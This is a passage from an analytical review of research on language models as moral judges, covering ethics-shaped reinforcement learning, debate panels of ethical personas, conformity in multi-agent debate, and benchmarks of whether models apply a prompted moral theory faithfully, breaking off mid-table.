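The number λ controls how heavily the agent is penalized for departing from the base policy. Dubey and colleagues tried several values and found that 2.5 gave the best balance between the main task and the ethical goals. Suppose that at one point in the room the base policy goes up half the time and right half the time, and the new policy goes right 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.37 and the penalty is about 0.9. If the base policy had gone up 99% of the time and right 1%, the penalty would be about 9.6. Because the judges' reward is at most 1 per step, it can more easily outweigh the penalty where the base policy did not heavily favor one action.

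The second stage omits the original reward for the main task, so the penalty has to preserve the agent's skill. A driving agent, for example, no longer loses points for a collision. It still avoids collisions because the base policy did and because the judges, whose prompts give avoiding collisions as the primary objective, presumably rate them poorly.

Both tasks come from *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017), which also used Kullback–Leibler divergence, but to compare the agent's policy with one built from human data. AMULED instead penalizes the agent for diverging from a policy that has learned no ethics, so any moral improvement has to come from the language model. Once trained, the agent acts without using the language model.

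### Two small worlds

In Finding Milk, a robot crosses a room laid out as an 8-by-8 grid, from one corner to the opposite one. Five crying babies and six sleeping babies lie in the room. The robot comforts a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by entering its square. The shortest possible route takes 14 steps, and 3,432 routes are that short.

In Driving and Rescuing, a car moves through slower traffic on a five-lane road for 300 time steps. It should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in the traffic. The car rescues a grandmother by driving through her position. This takes no time, but it may require moving into a lane where the car will hit another vehicle.

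The table gives averages over 50 runs. The first agent had no ethical training, and the second learned from a reward that the researchers wrote by hand. The third learned from feedback that the paper calls "human" but that came from a program following fixed ethical rules. The fourth learned from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted only to "Behave as a moral agent," with no theory named.

| Source of ethical reward | Steps to milk | Crying babies comforted | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Rescues |
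|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Hand-written | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| Rule-based "human" feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| "Moral agent" | 15.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 53.8 | 9.2 |
| Consequentialist | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Deontological | 14.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| Virtue | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 74.5 | 14.7 |
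| Care | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| Social justice | 16.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 68.0 | 14.3 |
| All five combined | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |

In Finding Milk, the robot trained with all five judges together comforted nearly every crying baby, woke few sleeping ones, and made almost no detour. The robot trained with the hand-written reward, which gave one point for each crying baby and took one away for each sleeping baby, did slightly better, and its results showed that a shortest route could satisfy every goal at once.

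Driving is harder because its goals conflict. The hand-written reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane, and produced a reckless driver with 19.1 rescues and 12.5 collisions. The combined judges' reward produced 13.6 rescues and 2.0 collisions. The article's text gives the difference in rescues as 2.4%, but its figures make it about 29%. Dubey and colleagues consider the second result a better balance, and most people would probably agree. But whether 5.5 more rescues are worth 10.5 more collisions is a moral question that depends on how much harm a collision does, which the simulation doesn't specify.

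The combined judges beat the "human" feedback by 63% on crying babies and 38% on rescues, but that feedback came from a program written to pursue the same goals. The comparison therefore shows little about real people, who might have done much better than the program or wanted something else.

### Other ways of combining, and other models

Dubey and colleagues also tried simpler ways to combine the five judges. Under majority vote, the action that most judges rank first gets a reward of 1. Maximum belief takes the highest belief that any judge has in each action and rescales the results. In the example with actions A and B, this gives B 0.56 and A 0.44, because the dissenter holds the strongest single belief. Mean belief averages the judges' beliefs in each action. The table compares these rules, then shows results for the full method with other 2024 models in place of GPT-4o-mini.

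| Combination rule or model | Steps to milk | Crying babies comforted | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, GPT-4o-mini | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 13.5 |
| Maximum belief | 14.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Mean belief | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 12.2 |
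| Mistral NeMo (12B) | 14.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 67.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 14.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 130.3 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 20.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 12.2 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that their method handles conflicting moral signals better than the simpler rules, but the evidence for this is thin. Majority vote did about as well on both tasks, and the only statistically significant difference was that it changed lanes less often than the full method. This isn't surprising, since the full method turns 0.58 into 0.97, which is close to giving the winner everything. In driving, mean belief had the same number of collisions as the full method and significantly fewer lane changes. It also had slightly fewer rescues, but that difference could be due to chance.

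Mean belief was clearly worse in Finding Milk, but the reason may not be how it handles conflict. In the example, the full method gives A a reward 0.94 higher than B, while the plain average gives A a reward only 0.16 higher. If Dubey and colleagues used the same λ for every rule, the penalty would have held the agent with the weaker reward closer to the base policy. Consistent with this, the agent trained on mean belief comforted about as many crying babies as the base agent and made fewer lane changes than the agents trained with the other combination rules. Repeating the test with λ adjusted for each rule would show whether the full method's way of combining theories helps or just produces larger rewards.

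The full method and each of the three simpler rules for combining the judges led to fewer collisions than any single theory did. Avoiding collisions is the main objective in every judge's prompt, so many of the collisions are probably mistakes rather than moral choices. Combining the judges may simply have corrected individual errors, as it may have for the three fine-tuned models combined by expected choiceworthiness.

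The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of theory. With the full method, the number of sleeping babies woken ranged from 0.6 to 2.8 across the four models, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 across the five theories judged by GPT-4o-mini. Collisions ranged from 2.0 to 16.1 across models and from 3.5 to 8.7 across theories. Rescues were the only measure that varied more across theories than across models. If verdicts followed from the theories, competent models should agree, so the large gaps between models suggest that some couldn't apply the theories or couldn't understand the scene.

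### Did the judges follow their theories?

Naming a theory changed what the agent learned. The robot trained by the "moral agent" judge woke 3.0 sleeping babies, compared with 3.8 for the base policy, while those trained by judges prompted with the five named theories woke between 0.6 and 1.2. This counts against the simplest version of the single-moral-sense hypothesis, in which a theory's name changes only the answer's wording.

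But all five names changed the behavior in the same direction. Faithful judges should produce this result, because comforting a crying baby can count as good and waking a sleeping one as bad under every theory in the prompt, especially when neither requires a detour. We would also expect this result if mentioning any moral theory made the model give the babies more weight. Finding Milk contains no cases where the theories diverge, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. An invented theory with an impressive name and no content would have been a useful control.

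The "moral agent" prompt may also have been confusing. Dubey and colleagues write in their appendix that they made it by replacing the sentence that lists the credences. If they left the next sentence unchanged, the prompt still told the model to use credences that were no longer listed.

The theories can disagree more about driving, and the driving agents differed much more. Those trained by the virtue, care and social justice judges rescued 12.0 to 14.7 grandmothers. The agent trained by the consequentialist judge rescued 6.9, barely more than the base agent. Dubey and colleagues say that the consequentialist judge favored "inaction", and its agent did change lanes least, at 11.9 times per run.

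It's hard to find a consequentialist reason for this. Staying in lane would make sense if it prevented enough harm from collisions to outweigh the missed rescues, but this agent had 8.7 collisions, compared with 4.1 for the virtue judge's agent, which also rescued more than twice as many people. By consequentialist standards, the virtue judge's agent did better on the two outcomes that matter most in this task. The egoism in the consequentialist prompt doesn't explain the result either, because an egoistic driver might ignore the grandmothers but would surely avoid hitting other cars.

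The agents clearly learned different things from different judges, which doesn't fit the idea that the model has a single moral sense and gives the same verdicts whichever theory the prompt names. Stock associations would explain part of the difference. A model may connect "care" with the old woman with dementia described in the prompt, and "consequentialist" with cool detachment. But the agents' behavior is only indirect evidence of the verdicts. An agent may learn badly from accurate rewards, and each driving agent observes only its distance from the nearest car and grandmother in its own lane and the lanes beside it.

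Spatial mistakes are another possible explanation. Dubey and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini would sometimes notice a sleeping baby to the right, say that waking the baby went against its moral goals, and go right anyway because the milk was in that direction. Going up would have brought it just as close to the milk without waking anyone. In such cases the stated reason fits the theory, but the verdict doesn't follow from that reason. GPT-4o, a larger model, reasoned better about space when they gave it a similar prompt. If the wording of each theory leads to different spatial mistakes, the agents could behave differently without any difference in moral judgement. For example, the consequentialist judge may have misidentified which lane was safe.

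The shape of the reward could also have influenced the results. The judges' reward is never negative, so a robot that takes longer to reach the milk collects the reward more times. That might explain why the robot trained by the social justice judge took 16 steps and the larger Llama model's robot took 20, neither of which has an obvious moral explanation.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) shows how to detect when a reward drifts away from its theory. It trained a driving agent on ethical frameworks and added human feedback. With a utilitarian objective, the learned reward levelled off while actual utility, which the researchers measured separately, kept falling. The agent had learned what people reward in practice, which differed from what utilitarianism recommends. AMULED uses no human feedback, but its judges learned from human-written text, so they could bring in the same preferences.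 Without a separate measure of utility for the consequentialist agent, such drift would be hard to notice.

No ethicist checked the judges' verdicts. Dubey and colleagues test ethical correctness by measuring agreement with the rule-based "human" feedback, and acknowledge that this is only a technical validation. They suggest that ethicists could later check whether a sample of decisions is consistent with the theories. The driving task would be the better place to start. In the paper's sample prompt, the agent's own lane is clear, and moving left would rescue a grandmother but hit a car. If the prompt also stated how badly each person would be hurt, the ethicists could write down the utilitarian verdict before seeing the model's.

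## Debate panels of ethical personas

In a debate panel, the judges argue before they vote, and each can change its verdict after reading the others' arguments. AMULED's five judges, by contrast, never see one another's answers. Ouwerx and colleagues planned an exchange between delegates but didn't test it. Zohny (2025) went further in *Simulating Ethics* with ADEPT, a system in which six language-model personas discuss a problem in medical ethics and then choose a policy.

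### How ADEPT runs a panel

Each persona has a plain text file that lists its moral commitments, the questions it prefers to ask and a set of readings, and anyone can edit it. Some personas judge by a single ethical theory, such as consequentialism or virtue ethics. Others represent people with a stake in the decision, such as an intensive-care nurse or a disability-rights advocate.

The personas make opening statements, reply to one another, and then vote by secret ballot for one of the policies. ADEPT logs every prompt, reply and vote, so a reader can trace where an argument first appeared and which personas adopted it.

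The panel works more like a hospital committee than a moral parliament. Each persona has one vote, regardless of the credence given to its theory, so adding a second consequentialist would double consequentialism's votes. The personas also choose from a fixed list of policies, whereas delegates in a moral parliament can propose new ones. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a post about the project, Zohny suggests letting the personas bargain and amend proposals in later versions.

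### Two debates about ventilators

The test case is a hospital with too few ventilators for its patients during the Covid pandemic. Zohny had two panels debate the same four policies. A consequentialist, a virtue ethicist, a nurse and a disability-rights advocate sat on both panels. The first panel also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who were replaced in the second by a Kantian and a legal adviser.

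| Policy | Votes in the first debate | Votes in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessment: ventilate those most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if its user's outlook collapses | Consequentialist, nurse | None |
| Tie-break lottery: rank by prognosis, and settle ties by a lottery that slightly favors health staff and people from deprived areas | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, consequentialist, nurse, legal adviser |
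| One-shot: allocate once by prognosis, and withdraw only if treatment becomes futile | None | Virtue ethicist, Kantian |
| Essential workers: as in reassessment, with extra points for essential workers | None | None |

The tie-break lottery won both debates by four votes to two, but with different supporters. In the first, the disability-rights advocate and the care ethicist objected to taking a ventilator from someone who already had one, and suspected that prognosis scores hide bias. The Catholic bioethicist thought withdrawal came too close to intentional killing. The consequentialist and the nurse answered that reassessment saves more lives and that safeguards could make it humane.

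In the second debate, the legal adviser argued that reassessment and the essential-worker policy might break British law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The nurse switched to the lottery after hearing this. The consequentialist also switched to it, after considering lawsuits, lost public trust and the distress of staff who would have to withdraw ventilators. The virtue ethicist switched from the lottery to the one-shot policy, joining the Kantian.

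The paper's abstract says that four continuing personas changed their final positions, but only three changed their votes. Even if all four had voted as they did in the first debate, the lottery would still have won the second, with three votes against two for reassessment and one for the one-shot policy.

### Persuasion and drift

Debate can improve a verdict by raising a consideration that a judge working alone would miss. Suppose the act utilitarian recommends Ruth's lie, and another panelist points out that the lender, once cheated, will refuse to help anybody else. If that refusal would lower future borrowers' total well-being by more than 58 units, the utilitarian should change its verdict, because asking openly is then the better option under its own theory.

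A persona drifts when it moves towards the group for a reason that doesn't count under its theory. A utilitarian that stopped supporting the lie because the Kantian had spoken movingly about respect, without changing its estimate of the consequences, would no longer be judging as a utilitarian. In a compromise, by contrast, a delegate may vote for its second choice to avoid a worse result, while its ranking of the options under its theory stays the same. A vote after bargaining therefore doesn't necessarily reveal its theory's verdict.

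By this standard the consequentialist's switch looks reasonable, since lawsuits, distress and distrust are all consequences. A careful consequentialist would still ask how many lives reassessment saves and whether the lawsuits outweigh them. One could check for drift by adding the legal adviser's claims to the case description and having the consequentialist judge it without the other personas. If it still chose the lottery, the information would be enough to explain the change.

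The virtue ethicist's switch is harder to explain. This persona favored the lottery when it debated with a Catholic and a care ethicist, but the one-shot policy when it debated with a Kantian, although the patients and policies were the same. Virtue ethics leaves so much to practical wisdom that neither vote is clearly a mistake, so drift is hard to detect in this persona.

The minority's reasoning in the second debate also has a gap. The Kantian and the virtue ethicist held that duty and character forbid taking a ventilator from a patient already using it to benefit someone else. This rules out reassessment and the essential-worker policy, but it doesn't clearly rule out the lottery, which Zohny says also avoids withdrawing ventilators for reallocation. A Kantian might have objected that the lottery favors health staff for their usefulness, which would have explained the vote better.

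### What two debates can show

Zohny ran each panel once, and language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If each continuing persona picks its usual policy 80% of the time and one particular alternative the other 20%, its votes in two runs would differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Three or more of the four continuing personas would then change their votes about one time in ten, even if no persona had been replaced. The 80% is an assumption, but the example shows why the same panel needs to be run more than once.

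The personas voted by secret ballot only at the end, so there is no record of how each would have voted before the discussion. Zohny also replaced two members at once. The transcripts connect the nurse's switch to the legal adviser, but a reason given in a transcript may not be what changed the vote. Replacing one member at a time would test each member's influence more directly.

Zohny concludes that a panel's membership can materially change the outcome even when the factual inputs stay the same. The arguments and coalitions changed, but the winning policy didn't. The debates also started with the same factual inputs, but the legal adviser added claims about the law during the second one. Such claims need checking, because some personas cited studies that don't exist, and an invented fact could change a panel's verdict.

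In the Uehiro Oxford Institute post, Zohny describes ADEPT as a "controlled laboratory for moral reasoning" that maps where values conflict and which arguments matter, and doesn't want it to serve as an oracle that gives the correct answer. The logs suit this kind of mapping, and a hospital committee could find a useful objection in them even if the persona that raised it was unfaithful to its theory. Using the panel to learn what Kantians think is riskier. Zohny recognizes this and suggests peer review of the persona files.

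### Groups of identical models approve of more harm

Researchers can isolate the effect of discussion only by comparing the same model's verdicts with and without it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* made this comparison with six models from 2024 and 2025, none of which was assigned an ethical theory to represent.

In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the model were told to seek consensus and discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each copy rated the act privately. The researchers ran every trial three times. For most of the dilemmas, a higher rating meant more approval of harming someone for a greater good.

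They measured the shift in log-odds. If a model answering alone rates acts above a given point on the scale with probability *p*, its odds of doing so are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a shift of β multiplies those odds by *e*^β. The last column below applies each model's shift to a hypothetical model that gives a rating above 4 in 30% of cases when it answers alone.

| Model | Shift in groups (log-odds) | What 30% would become |
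|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 43% |

GPT-4.1's shift was statistically significant only in groups of three. The kind of harm mattered more than group size. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, as later presented at the NeurIPS conference, reports a shift of 0.64 for personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to save five, and close to zero for impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result.

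One printed discussion shows how a rating can climb. An enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, and on both if the parent refuses to choose. The first copy rates choosing a child at 2, and the second suggests that the coercion justifies a 3. The first then moves to 4, and the second, which has by now introduced the idea of "moral resilience", moves to 5. The first copy repeats the phrase approvingly and goes to 5 as well. Each copy treats the other's increase as part of the reason for its own, although the number of children who would survive was clear from the start.

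Human groups also become more willing to accept harm for a greater good. Psychologists have suggested that people in groups might care more about consequences, care less about moral norms, or be less reluctant to act. To separate these explanations, the researchers used scenarios that vary whether acting does the most good and whether it breaks a norm. An earlier study of human groups used the same approach and attributed the whole shift to greater sensitivity to consequences.

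Averaged across the six models, the groups became significantly more approving only of acts that did the most good and broke no norm. This resembles the human pattern, although the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.045). The pattern differed between models. GPT-4.1 groups became more approving of breaking a norm when doing so did the most good, while QwQ groups favored the best outcome more generally. Llama 3.3 groups became more favorable to some choices with the worst outcomes, which no utilitarian would accept. "More utilitarian" therefore describes the change in ratings better than the reasoning behind it.

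This is a concern for panels of personas, because a deontologist could become more tolerant of harm without hearing any argument that a deontologist should accept. But the effect may not carry over directly, since these models had no theory to defend and were asked to reach consensus. The solo models also answered only once, so part of the shift might come from reconsidering a case at length rather than from being in a group. In ADEPT's second debate, the consequentialist moved the other way and abandoned the policy it had said would save the most lives. The researchers expect a group's starting positions to matter, and the conference abstract of *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports that some prompts and mixtures of agents strengthen the effect while others reduce it.

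*MAEBE* (2025) likewise found that one can't directly predict a group's moral preferences from those of its members in isolation. So a judge that is faithful to its theory when tested alone may not stay faithful in a debate.

### Speaking order

The rules of the debate also affect which models change their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models debate 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that also supplied the longer commonsense items in ETHICS. They chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. Over up to four rounds, the models assigned blame by picking one of five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was.

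In the simultaneous version, both models gave a verdict before seeing the other's, and they saw each other's verdicts only if they disagreed. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In their debates with GPT-4.1, Claude revised its first verdict 28.2% of the time and Gemini 41.2%.

In the sequential version, the second model saw the first one's verdict before answering, and GPT-4.1 became easily swayed. First-round agreement, which was 66.1% when the models answered simultaneously, rose to nearly 90% when Claude went first but fell to about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

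Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated stubbornness from conformity with a statistical model that gives each possible verdict *v* a score:

score(*v*) = baseline + α × (1 if *v* was the model's own last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (number of times *v* came up in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (number of times *v* has already come up in this round)

The baseline reflects the model's general leanings and the particular dilemma. The probability of a verdict is proportional to *e* raised to its score. The table shows how much each influence multiplies the odds of a verdict.

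| Model | It was the model's own last verdict | Each time it came up in earlier rounds | Each time it has come up in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

If evenly torn between two verdicts, GPT-4.1 would choose the one the previous speaker had just given about 90% of the time, and Claude would do so about 51% of the time. GPT-4.1 gave slightly more weight to a verdict it had just heard than to its own from the previous round, so whether it appeared firm or pliable depended on the speaking order.

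Instructions helped only a little. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three revised more often but didn't reach agreement more often, and GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. Telling the models to concentrate on convincing their opponent made them revise less.

The models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as honest communication or empathy. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, compared with 6 to 17% in debates where they never agreed. Real persuasion would produce this pattern, but so would a model adopting its opponent's verdict and then borrowing the reasons. The second possibility is especially damaging in a panel of ethical theories, because a Kantian persona that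 borrows the utilitarian's reasons no longer represents Kantian ethics.

These models had no theories to represent either, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen say that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently. Whatever the model, a panel can collect private verdicts before anyone speaks, vary the order of speakers, and collect private verdicts again afterwards. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, had already compared private answers before and after a discussion to study how well agents maintain cultural personas. The same comparison would show how far each theory's persona moves, and a control with the new facts but no discussion would help explain why.

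### Compromise, credences and unresolved disagreement

Debate alone doesn't reliably produce a compromise. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested panels of three agents representing stakeholders rather than ethical theories. When the agents argued for three rounds over a fixed list of actions, only 6% of debates reached full consensus. Letting them propose new actions, with a moderator who could combine the proposals, raised this to 9%. A coherent combined proposal emerged in 82% of the debates, but the agents didn't settle on it by themselves.

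When the moderator showed the agents the combined proposal, none rejected it outright, but each wanted a different change. The moderator then merged the changes into one text and asked for a yes or no. 78 of 82 panels accepted unanimously, so most of the agreement came from the procedure. The final text addressed nearly all the requested changes, which suggests real accommodation, but a "yes" shows only that an agent preferred the text to rejecting it. A Kantian agent could vote yes and still think another policy was right.

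Agreement can also hide the loss of facts and viewpoints during a discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracked both and found that agents could converge while losing them. If the deontologist's objection disappears before the vote, the final verdict will not show that anyone raised it.

Few experiments seem to give ethical theories explicit voting weights. The closest recent example is *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, which has six delegates. Five represent Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-ethics and Kyoto School views, and the sixth represents norms for cooperating with distant agents that one can't communicate with or influence. The project varied the sixth delegate's voting weight from 0% to 90% and had the parliament write constitutions (instructions for an AI system) at different weights. It then gave these constitutions to models including Claude Opus 4.6,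 Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 and measured how much their choices differed from those they made without a constitution.

The test used 30 cases designed so that the sixth delegate's reasoning and standard alignment reasoning lead to different choices. But the measured choices come from models that read the finished constitution, so a shift shows that they follow its text, not that the Kantian delegate argued like a Kantian when the parliament wrote it. The effect of the weights also depends on the voting rule, which the project's overview doesn't name. Under simple majority voting, a delegate with 51% of the votes has as much power as one with 90%, while under proportional chances voting the delegate with 90% would have much more.

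Other designs don't give the theories votes. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the ethical theory is a setting of the adjudicator that assesses the debate, so a researcher can change the theory and see how the agents' conclusions change. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for public policy whose agents each have a demographic background and a value system. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that doesn't answer an objection concedes it. If the agents still disagree at the end, the system reports the disagreement as a result, along with an assessment of each proposal under several value systems.

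## Do models follow the theory they are told to follow?

Combining verdicts helps only if a model prompted as a Kantian judges as a Kantian would. Researchers can check this by describing a theory to the model, giving it a case, and comparing its answer with what the theory implies.

In an early study, *Rethinking Machine Ethics* (2023), Zhou and colleagues put established moral theories into language models' instructions and tested the models' judgements on datasets derived from those theories. Later experiments have also examined the models' reasoning and changed the wording to see whether the answers stay the same.

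### Not knowing a theory and softening it

Kant argued in a 1797 essay that you must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where your friend is hiding. Most people find this very hard to accept, which makes it a useful test. If a model told to judge as Kant did approves of the lie, there are two likely explanations.

The model may be unable to work out what the theory implies, perhaps because it never learned Kant's conclusion or because it can't identify the maxim and test it. Or it may be able to reach the conclusion but soften it into something more people would accept, for example by answering that respect for persons requires protecting the friend. A fuller description of the theory should fix the first problem. It may not fix the second, because the model had already learned what the description contains.

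Separate questions could tell these failures apart. A researcher could ask the model what Kant concluded about the murderer, then ask it to judge the case as Kant would. A model that correctly reports Kant's ban on lying but still approves of the lie is softening his view. Because the model may have memorized Kant's answer, the researcher should also try a less familiar case, such as a hospital receptionist who lies to a violent man about which ward his wife is in. Here the researcher would ask for the receptionist's maxim, then whether it passes Kant's test, and then for the verdict.

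The single-moral-sense hypothesis predicts that models will soften a theory's conclusions wherever those conclusions are unpopular. It doesn't predict that models will describe the theory badly, so a model could answer questions about Kant's ethics correctly and still apply it poorly when judging cases.

### Expert rubrics for five theories

*MoReBench* tests whether a model can reason within a moral theory that the prompt explains. Its MoReBench-Theory set contains 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Three of the theories are Bentham's utilitarianism, Kant's deontology and Aristotle's virtue ethics. The other two base morality on agreement. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under David Gauthier's contractarianism, an act is right if it follows rules that rational, self-interested people would settle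 on by bargaining.

The theory set draws its dilemmas from the same sources as the main benchmark. In one main benchmark case, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue when a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. Each prompt in the theory set names a theory, defines it in a paragraph, and asks for reasoning and a decision.

The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write the rubrics. Each rubric lists at least 20 things that an answer should or shouldn't contain, with weights from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviews it. As the researchers describe the scoring, a perfect answer gets 100% and an answer that does everything wrong gets 0:

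score = total weight of the satisfied criteria / total weight of all criteria

The totals ignore minus signs, and an answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. A much shorter rubric for a Kantian judgement of Ruth's false promise might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States Ruth's maxim | +3 |
| Asks whether everyone could act on it | +3 |
| Notes that the lie uses the lender merely as a means | +2 |
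| Concludes that the false promise is wrong | +3 |
| Justifies the promise by the good it would do | −3 |

Suppose a model states the maxim, tests it and notes how the lie uses the lender, but then decides that Ruth's duty to help the family makes the promise permissible. The model has softened the theory at the last step, yet it still satisfies criteria worth 11 of the 14 points and scores 79%. In a rubric with 20 or more criteria, the verdict would usually make up an even smaller share of the score.

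The researchers tested 14 models from 2025. They separately graded each model's final answer and its thinking trace, which is the reasoning it produces before answering. The table gives the average score for each theory, with the lowest and highest model scores in brackets.

| Theory | Thinking trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9% (44.6–75.4) | 77.4% (70.4–81.3) |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | 64.8% (33.3–79.0) | 76.0% (66.4–81.8) |
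| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6% (41.3–72.0) | 73.1% (62.9–79.4) |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0% (27.9–74.7) | 73.5% (63.6–78.5) |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7% (27.3–72.2) | 68.8% (55.0–78.3) |

The models did best on Kant and Bentham in both columns. The researchers suggest this is because these theories are more common in academic writing, or because training on people's preferences favors them.

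Most of the large differences between models are in the thinking traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% on virtue ethics for its trace but 74.6% for its answer. The traces of closed models tend to be summaries, so a low score may only mean that the summary left things out. In the final answers, virtue ethics was 3.9 points behind Kantian deontology, about half the gap in the traces. People who use a per-theory judge mostly see its final answer, so the answer scores in the right-hand column matter more to them.

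Length also affects these scores, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The two Claude models had the lowest overall scores for final answers and wrote the shortest ones, averaging under 3,000 characters. The other models averaged between 4,200 and 8,000.

Results on the main benchmark suggest that even a good Kantian would not score 100%, which makes the 77% hard to read as an exam mark. The researchers asked philosophers to write high-quality arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the benchmark's dilemmas, and these averaged 53%. Arguments by other philosophers for the opposite conclusions averaged 55%. The models' final answers on the main benchmark were longer and averaged 72%. They probably weren't better philosophy, and the rubrics seem to reward coverage more than a short, well-chosen argument.

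The grading adds some noise. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The researchers compared its decisions with an expert's on 7,176 criteria from the main benchmark, using macro-F1, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 50 for chance agreement. The model scored 77 and a second expert scored 75, so the model is a reasonable substitute for a human grader, but human graders often disagree. If the experts accepted similar numbers of criteria, a score of 75 corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.5, although the researchers report 0.75.

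### What the rubric scores leave open

Each theory in MoReBench-Theory has its own 30 dilemmas, so the scores for different theories aren't directly comparable. The Kantian dilemmas may have been easier, or their rubrics more generous. The paper reports that the differences between theories are statistically significant, even after adjusting for some models being better overall. But this analysis uses the 14 models' average scores, so it shows that models tend to score low on the same sets of dilemmas. It doesn't show that a new set of 30 Kantian dilemmas would be as easy as the old one.

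Using separate dilemmas for each theory also prevents the most useful comparison, which is grading each answer against both a Kantian and a utilitarian rubric. A faithful Kantian answer should score well on the Kantian rubric and much worse on the utilitarian one, while a general discussion of duties, consequences and everybody's interests might do fairly well on both. Without that comparison, a high score could reflect thoroughness rather than faithfulness to the theory.

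Low scores are ambiguous too. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave twelve frontier models a task much closer to working out what a theory implies. Each model had to take a moral principle, identify what matters in a situation, and set out the steps from premises to verdict. The initial scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task caused much of the problem. A model may therefore understand a principle but lose marks for setting out its argument in the wrong form.

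The choice of cases can also make models look better than they are. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* discusses two experiments by Kilov and colleagues. In one, which used standard vignettes from published datasets, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-experts on four of five dimensions of moral competence. The other used new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. MINT Lab takes the two experiments as evidence that the impressive results on standard vignettes don't hold up under closer scrutiny.

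Part of a per-theory judge's job is to identify which facts count under the theory. A vignette that states a conflict between honesty and compassion already gives the judge some of those facts. To test for ignorance fairly, researchers would need cases that don't point out the relevant facts and a format that lets the model answer in its own way.

### The same theory in different words

*Incoherent by Design?* used four dilemmas to test whether models stay consistent when the wording changes. It used three prompts for each combination of dilemma and theory. All three describe the same situation and end by asking "Is this morally correct?", but the sentence before the question differs. In each prompt, that sentence expresses a consideration that reflects the theory without naming the theory.

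Three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each gave three answers for every dilemma and theory. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Gemini and human annotators, and checked each pair of answers from the same model for conflicts. This gave three pairs per model, or nine in total, for each dilemma and theory. The table shows how many of the nine conflicted.

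| Dilemma | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
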